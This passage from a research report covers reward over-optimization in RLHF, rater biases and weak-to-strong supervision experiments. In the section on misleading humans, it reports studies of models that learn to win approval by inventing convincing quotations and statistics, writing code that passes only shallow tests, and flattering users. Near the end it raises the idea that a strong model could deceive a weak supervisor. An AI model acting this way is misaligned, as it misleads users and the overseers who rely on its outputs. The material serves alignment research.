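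Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times did not help the way four times as much data did. Larger policies gained less from optimization because they started out better, but they over-optimized about as much as smaller ones.

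Gao and colleagues separate two reasons why a learned reward misleads, one of which is noise. If the learned reward equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting for a high reward partly selects for noise. When the noise has three times the variance of quality, true quality rises on average by only a quarter as much as the reward. This kind of noise therefore makes the average gain smaller but never turns it into a loss.

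The other is drift towards outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, which the penalty in RLHF is meant to limit. For example, longer answers may be better among ordinary samples, so the reward model learns to favor length, and the policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. Gao and colleagues think this drift explains most of the fall. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited data from the starting policy doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the version that best fits the starting policy's outputs generally isn't the one that best fits the new policy's outputs. They refit the reward model during training, giving more weight to the comparisons that most resemble what the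 policy now writes. This improved results on Reddit summaries and a chat task without new labels.

### A rater whose errors follow a pattern

The large reward model's labels were correct by definition, so the experiment could not capture the errors of real raters. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labelers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they want, and that the experiment leaves out the over-optimization this causes.

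A rater with a consistent bias is himself an imperfect measure of quality, so a policy can over-optimize against him too. Suppose he gives polish twice as much weight as accuracy, and the two vary equally among the policy's answers. If ρ is the correlation between them, his r for accuracy is

r = (1 + 2ρ) / √(5 + 4ρ)

When polish and accuracy are unrelated, r is 0.45, and selecting answers by his choices still improves accuracy. r turns negative only when ρ falls below −0.5. Such a negative correlation may be rare early in training, when more careful answers are often better written and more accurate. It becomes more likely once the policy has run out of ways to be more accurate, because it can still make its answers more impressive by inventing evidence.

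*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes one such bias, which leads models to agree too readily with their users. It gives conditions under which this bias in the preference data skews the reward and then changes the model's behavior.

### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose two tasks whose right answers they could establish independently. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the tests that came with the problem (34 on average).

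Both starting models had seven billion parameters and had learned by imitation, one from answers with arguments and the other from correct programs. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning. For the questions, they used two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of such arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. A pilot study had found that people check a program by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

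Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to the questions and had three minutes for each judgment. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each judgment and could run the code. The table gives changes in approval in percentage points. Its last column covers only cases where both models were wrong.

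| Task and reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the study as an example, reports a 1.8-point drop in correctness in the same case where it reports a 9.4-point rise in approval. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than right, which corresponds to a negative r.

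The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after reinforcement learning and wrote slightly more tests for them. But those programs were harder to read, so the evaluators had to rely on their tests, and faulty programs often passed. In one example, the program written after reinforcement learning passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the starting model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. When answering questions, the model argued more consistently for wrong answers after reinforcement learning and invented more convincing quotations and statistics.

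Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness. The models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### A flaw in the experiment

These numbers need a strong caveat. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), a blog-track post for the machine learning conference ICLR, reports that the study's code cut the passages so short during training that the policy could not have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models were given no passage. Neither the policy nor the reward models could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the reward models could still score arguments higher for sounding good.

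They repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, using a newer model that could read the whole passage and reason before answering. They also gave the reward model the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the other question-answering setup. In the programming task, they found that the software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

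Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the study shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF. They report that the original researchers replied that the limits on what raters could check were deliberate and reflected real conditions, in which people can't check everything either.

The flaw makes the experiment more relevant to outmatched raters in one way, because a reward model without the passage resembles a rater who doesn't know the subject. The repeat shows how much changes when the judge has the information. But a developer would rarely collect judgments from people who had seen none of the source, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to normal practice. The human evaluators also lacked time more than skill. They had the passage, but reading 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour, and people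 without a time limit had supplied the correct answers.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different setup. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. On a set of marketplace questions, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and statements that were true but misleading.

### Features that raters judge well and badly

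A single preference doesn't show which features a rater can judge. To break that judgment into parts, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowd workers score news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers from 1 to 5, and another group mark whether each contained any of ten kinds of error.

On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the workers agreed at 0.94 on whether a model had refused a request and at 0.64 on whether an answer contained a factual error. Refusals also lowered the overall scores most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source lowered them much less. The workers' general impression of an answer affected their other judgments. When they saw an answer written for a different request, they rightly marked it irrelevant, but they also rated it less factual, although its facts had not changed.

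The researchers then instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowd workers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They judged that cautious answers had more factual errors than ordinary answers did, whereas the researchers found fewer. So a policy trained on these workers' judgments of accuracy could learn to sound certain even where that made it less accurate.

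Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the correlation alone doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may also sound more confident. They also found that Llama 2's chat model, trained on a great deal of human feedback, was more assertive than other models with the same quality score, but the models differed in many other ways. The "expert" labels came from the researchers, who knew what they were testing.

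### Experts and non-experts judging chatbots

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level compared physicians' answers to medication questions with a chatbot's. All three preferred the physician's answer in at least 97% of the 70 cases, but they agreed much less about which answers contained false information.

| Evaluator | Preferred the physician | Found errors in the chatbot's answers | Found errors in the physicians' answers |
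|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 98.6% | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 97.1% | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 100% | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The beginner's choices would have trained a reward model to tell these two kinds of answer apart about as well as the expert's. This supports the ranking premise, but the two kinds of answer differed greatly in quality. The last column would matter more to a developer who wanted to improve on the physicians' answers, and in that column the expert found errors three times as often as the beginner.

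Lay people did worse in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. Its 300 participants couldn't reliably tell chatbot answers from doctors' answers. They rated the chatbot answers that physicians had labeled accurate higher than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors' answers. So their ratings carried some information about accuracy among the chatbot's answers, but their choice between an inaccurate chatbot answer and a doctor's answer would have been close to chance.

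*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compared ratings from ten lay people and five physicians. The lay people rated every model favorably and hardly distinguished between them, which would leave a reward model little to learn. For ChatGPT, they tended to find answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them more complete and accurate. For Gemini, they trusted the answers that the physicians rated more accurate. With so few people, either pattern could be chance, but the first would be a serious problem for a developer who trained on lay preferences, because the answers that lay people found easier to understand would tend to be less accurate.

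Experts also make errors in judgment. In *LEXam* (2025), a test of legal reasoning, three Swiss-trained lawyers independently scored 50 exam answers, and their scores correlated at 0.70 on average. If they agreed only because their scores partly tracked true quality, each lawyer's correlation with true quality (r) was about 0.84. That is higher than any estimate for hired labelers earlier in this report, though exam answers may be easier to grade than open-ended ones. No lay readers scored the answers, so the study doesn't show how much legal training helped. Wen and colleagues' programmers were all experienced too, and the researchers list not testing less or more capable evaluators as a limitation. The evidence for a large gap between lay and expert judges therefore comes mainly from medicine.

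### Whether imitation does better

Training a model to imitate experts doesn't require anyone to judge their answers. A developer can find experts by their qualifications, which are easier to check than their answers. If raters prefer confident errors, imitation also avoids selecting for those errors.

In the selection model, a policy that imitates experts whose work averages 1 produces outputs that average 0.8. If raters with r = −0.1 then choose among 16 of its outputs, the average falls to 0.62. A developer with expert demonstrations but raters who lack the skill to judge the task would do better to stop after SFT, or to use the raters only for features they judge reliably, such as whether an answer follows the requested format.

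But the demonstrators have to be experts. *ALFA* (2025), a project on training models to ask patients good questions, took human-written examples from a Reddit forum where members can prove that they are medical professionals. A language model compared the members' questions with those of several trained models. Questions by experts won 50.5% of the time, and questions by other members won 35.9%. The two groups responded to different patients, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a policy that copied the non-experts would start well behind one that copied the experts.

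Imitation can also teach a model to give answers that look right but may be wrong, as happened when Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on trivia questions it couldn't answer. Expert demonstrations avoid the rater's bias, but the model must still be able to learn the expertise.

Imitation and preference feedback both fail when nobody can do the task or judge it. Demonstrations contain the demonstrators' errors, and comparisons contain noise or a preference for answers that look good. Researchers have tried giving raters model-written critiques, test cases and debates between models, though Wen and colleagues note that few have tested such help on errors that are hard to spot. If such help doesn't work, a developer has to wait for a result anyone can see, such as a program crashing or a patient recovering. These results can be slow, and they can depend on much more than the quality of the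 answer, as when a strong brief loses in court.

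## Weak models as stand-ins for outmatched raters

Researchers can't measure whether training worked on a task that nobody can do or judge. They can simulate the situation by using tasks with known answers and having a small language model stand in for the outmatched person. A larger model learns from the small one, and researchers check its performance against the known answers. They call the small model the teacher or supervisor and the large one the student.

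This setup also helps test the argument about judging because researchers can vary the teacher's skill by changing its size and have the same teacher both write demonstrations and compare outputs. None of the large studies of human raters had each person do both.

### Learning from a weaker teacher's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing to pretrain as the smallest.

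1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers and record its accuracy (weak).
2. Have it label new examples, fine-tune a large model on those labels, and record that model's accuracy (weak-to-strong).
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers (ceiling).

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

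The researchers used 22 language classification datasets, a set of chess puzzles, and the human comparisons that OpenAI collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. On the classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. In chess, students recovered more than 40% when the teacher was only a little weaker and almost nothing when it was much weaker. On reward modeling, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

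The first two results count against the premise that a model trained by imitation cannot outperform its demonstrators. The students learned from demonstrations, which were moves in chess and answers in classification, yet they outperformed the teachers that supplied them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong pretrained model already has much of the relevant knowledge, so the labels only need to indicate which task to do.

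This works only while the student copies its teacher imperfectly. With unlimited labels, the student should learn to reproduce the teacher's mistakes too, and the PGR should fall to zero. The researchers saw the start of this in reward modeling, where a student with a much weaker teacher improved at first and then lost accuracy before the end of the first pass through the data. One remedy was an extra training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this term raised the median PGR on classification from about 25% to nearly 80%.

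The poor result on reward modeling matters most for preference feedback. The teacher learned from human comparisons and then labeled new pairs for the student, which tested whether a reward model can outperform the rater that supplied its labels, and the student did so only slightly. First fine-tuning the student to predict the text of the conversations, without using the preference labels, raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies the same design to reward models and warns that gains on familiar kinds of comparison can fail when the preferences shift.

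### One weak teacher that demonstrates and judges

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested this argument in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. They fine-tuned one copy of a small model as a writer, to produce answers, and another as a judge, to choose between two answers. The judge was trained on pairs of one correct answer and one from a half-trained version of the writer. The writer then supplied demonstrations for a larger model, and the judge compared the larger model's outputs.

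The tasks were solving math word problems, writing database queries and following instructions safely. The teachers had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the students had 7 or 70 billion.

After SFT, students again outperformed their teacher on every task but scored well below students trained on correct answers. Several rounds of DPO on the teacher's comparisons then raised scores little or not at all, and sometimes lowered them. On the math problems, DPO improved the same SFT model when a perfect judge made the comparisons, so the problem was either the teacher's judgments or how DPO handles bad judgments.

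Ye and colleagues blame over-optimization. When comparisons were unreliable, quality fell unless DPO heavily penalized drift from the SFT model. But the SFT model had copied many of the teacher's errors, and a policy kept close to it could not unlearn them.

They found a better use for the same kind of comparison, which they call iterative label refinement:

1. Split the demonstrations in half and fine-tune a model on each half.
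2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it did not see.
3. Ask the teacher to compare each original demonstration with the new answer.
4. Replace the demonstrations that lost, up to 15% of the total per round, starting with those the teacher was surest about.
5. Run SFT on the revised set, starting again from the pretrained model, and repeat.

This did better than DPO in all four combinations of task and model sizes. Replacing demonstrations without using the weak teacher's comparisons made the student worse, so the teacher's judgments did contain useful information. Part of the advantage over DPO may come from the pairs being compared. The teacher had learned to tell a small model's flawed answer from a good one, which resembles comparing an original demonstration with a larger model's answer. In DPO, it had to choose between two answers by the larger model.

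In this trial, a teacher that could neither write nor judge well contributed more through its demonstrations than through the preference training added on top of them. The trial covered only DPO, and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model might have given a different result.

The researchers repeated the experiment with people under time pressure. Online workers had one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 instructions and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison of answers. They could not look anything up. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a machine learning method), described it as a forest that does not appear on maps. Another worker compared that answer with a model's correct one and chose the model's.

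Refinement again beat DPO, whose gains leveled off under a light penalty and came slowly under a heavy one. The results most resembled those of the simulated trials with bad demonstrations and reliable comparisons. Ye and colleagues infer that comparing these answers was still fairly easy at that speed. This is some evidence that judging is easier than demonstrating in language tasks, since the same kind of worker wrote poor answers in twice the time. However, the instructions were ordinary, and the workers were short of time, which is different from lacking the skill.

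### Two poor answers and the difference between them

A teacher can also help without judging answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired answers from a weak model with answers from an even weaker one, always labeled the first model's answer as better, and trained a stronger model on the pairs with DPO.

Their main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open eight-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT. The original Tülu 3 project had collected answers to about 271,000 prompts from models with up to about 72 billion parameters, and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used two small models in place of the original answering models and GPT-4o. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, math, coding, instruction following and similar skills.

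| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several stronger models | 63.0 |

In a pilot study, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Training it with SFT to imitate the preferred answers from weaker models lowered its score to 56.1, while DPO on the full pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised it to 64.5.

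The averages in the table hide the 3B Qwen teacher's strength in math. It scored 63.1 on a set of competition problems, while the student rose from 31.2 to 42.6 and so remained below its teacher. The results on following precise instructions are clearer evidence that a student can learn from a weaker teacher, because the Qwen model scored 64.0 and the student improved from 71.3 to 78.6.

In a toy experiment that isolates the mechanism, the researchers counted the bold section headings in a model's answers and trained it on answers with only two or three, fewer than it normally wrote.

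| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

SFT trains the model to imitate an answer. DPO raises the probability of one answer relative to another, so whatever the two have in common largely cancels out, and the model learns the direction from worse to better but not where to stop. For example, a model trained to prefer three headings to two turned almost every word into a heading.

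Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier. Picture the perfect classifier as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and every other classifier as an arrow at some angle to it. A classifier's accuracy is 1 minus its angle divided by 180°. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, their arrows lie 36°, 54° and 72° from the truth. Let α be the cosine of each angle. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves its arrow in the direction

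v = θ_better − θ_worse

where each θ is a teacher's arrow, scaled to length 1. The part of v that points towards the truth is α_better − α_worse, here 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28. It is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however bad both are.

The rest of v consists of the teachers' errors, which do harm if they line up with the student's own. They rarely line up, because unrelated errors in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. With these accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs improve the student.

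The theorem guarantees an improvement, but not a large one. If the errors of all three classifiers are unrelated, the student's best possible accuracy under the formulas is about 80.2%, and training far past that point lowers it towards 57%. If the two teachers make the same errors to different degrees, most of the errors cancel and the student can reach about 87%. That may be one reason why two sizes of the same model make a useful pair, although language models are much more complicated than these classifiers.

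Like D-REX in the Atari games, the method needs no judge, only knowledge of which of two sources is better on average. The labels can be wrong for many individual pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels 80.5% of the time, and using its choices instead gave almost the same result (62.9 against 63.4). *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extends the finding to long reasoning. One pass of SFT on a weak generator's answers made the model worse, while DPO on pairs from that generator helped about as much as DPO on pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

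### Pairs that fail to teach

Some preference pairs don't help the student, and some make it worse. Geng and colleagues tried 21 pairings of Qwen models and found that gains grew with the quality gap between the two answers, then leveled off. The student's score fell in two pairings, where the 72B model's answers were preferred to those of the 32B or 14B model. In these pairings, both the preferred and rejected answers were far better than anything the student would write, and training made both less likely. The researchers suspect that the student was learning to avoid good behavior.

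The strongest contrary result comes from *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) started with a preference dataset in which a language model had judged answers from many models. They replaced those answers with ones from a single fixed pair of models at a time, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. On four benchmarks, the original data raised a one-billion-parameter OLMo model's score by an average of 4.80 points, while the fixed-pair data lowered it by an average of 0.14. Six other models also did worse with a fixed pair.

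They trace the failure to style. Suppose the preferred model uses some feature, such as headings, in a share p of its answers and the other model in a share q. A rule that always picks the answer with the feature, and guesses when both or neither have it, finds the preferred answer with probability

1/2 + |p − q| / 2

If p is 90% and q is 30%, headings alone identify the preferred answer 80% of the time. DPO can then satisfy its objective by training the model to add headings. More data from the same pair of models doesn't help, because the difference in heading use stays the same. Answers from more models do help, since the better model is no longer always the one that uses more headings. Adding generators without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested.

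This disagrees with the Tülu result, possibly because the experiments differ. Every preferred answer used to train the small OLMo model came from a larger model, so that test is stronger evidence that model size is a poor substitute for a judge than that weak teachers fail. Some of those pairs may also have resembled the two that hurt Tülu.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, found that the gains depend heavily on which pairs are used and how. They trained Qwen3-8B on pairs from several families of weaker models. Pairs from the best single family added 4.7 points on reasoning benchmarks and 3.0 on questions that require search. Training on one family's pairs after another left the model worse than before. Training a separate small set of weight changes for each family and merging them worked best, adding 6.8 and 7.3 points. SFT on the preferred answers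 of one of these weak models again produced a model that scored below the untrained student. On the search tasks, though, DPO cut the share of correctly formatted answers from 97% to 83%, and Sun and colleagues restored it by switching to a method whose objective includes imitation.

### Pooling many weak judges

Weak judges can also compensate for one another. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four sets of math, science and general knowledge problems. They then scored the answers with 33 open reward models and language model judges, and combined the scores with a method called Weaver.

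| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Best-ranked single reward model | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect judge | 91.9% |

Weaver closed about 82% of the gap between taking the first answer and having a perfect judge choose one. The plain average did badly because the judges' accuracy varied widely and it gave them all equal weight.

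Weaver weights the judges by estimated accuracy, using correct answers for only about 1% of the questions. It gets most of its information from how often the judges agree. Suppose half the answers are correct, and three judges are right with probabilities a, b and c and make independent errors. If a pair of judges agrees with probability g, then

2g − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

and likewise for the other pairs. If the pairs agree 62%, 56% and 54% of the time, the only solution in which the judges do better than chance is 80%, 70% and 60%. The estimate needs no answer key, but it depends on the errors being independent. If all the judges like long answers, they will agree often and seem accurate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding more judges brought smaller and smaller gains, partly because the judges shared biases on hard questions.

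Many of these judges were about as large as the model they judged, so they were weak in accuracy more than in size. In a second test, an 8B model wrote the answers and no judge was larger. Weaver reached 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for choosing the most common answer. Judges no larger than the writer can thus find good answers that the writer produces only some of the time.

### From weak models to people

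The arithmetic behind these results also applies to people. Their independent errors average out, and one group's work can be better than another's even when both are bad. A developer might, for example, pair drafts by experienced and inexperienced workers without asking anyone to judge them, though style differences like those that misled OLMo would probably appear there too.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their weak teachers' mistakes, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large one to reproduce. Human mistakes, however, are common in the text that language models learn from, so a capable model may predict them easily and copy them. That text also contains good answers to most of the test questions, but would contain few for a task beyond human skill. Both differences make results with weak models look better than results with outmatched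 people would.

These tests also never gave a strong model the chance to exploit its judge by searching for outputs that the judge wrongly approves. That happened in Wen and colleagues' study, where evaluators accepted more wrong answers after reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues measured how accurate their reward models were but did not train a policy against them. The DPO students that learned from weak pairs saw a fixed set of answers, and Weaver only chose among finished ones. The trial with a single weak teacher came closest, because each round of DPO used the policy's own new outputs, and preference training failed in that trial. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), which includes preference training among its tests, raises the further possibility that a strong student could deceive a weak supervisor.

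Burns and colleagues propose checking the analogy by having third-grade children supervise today's strongest models. To also test for exploitation, the researchers would have to keep training the model against the children's judgments after its answers became too hard for the children to follow.
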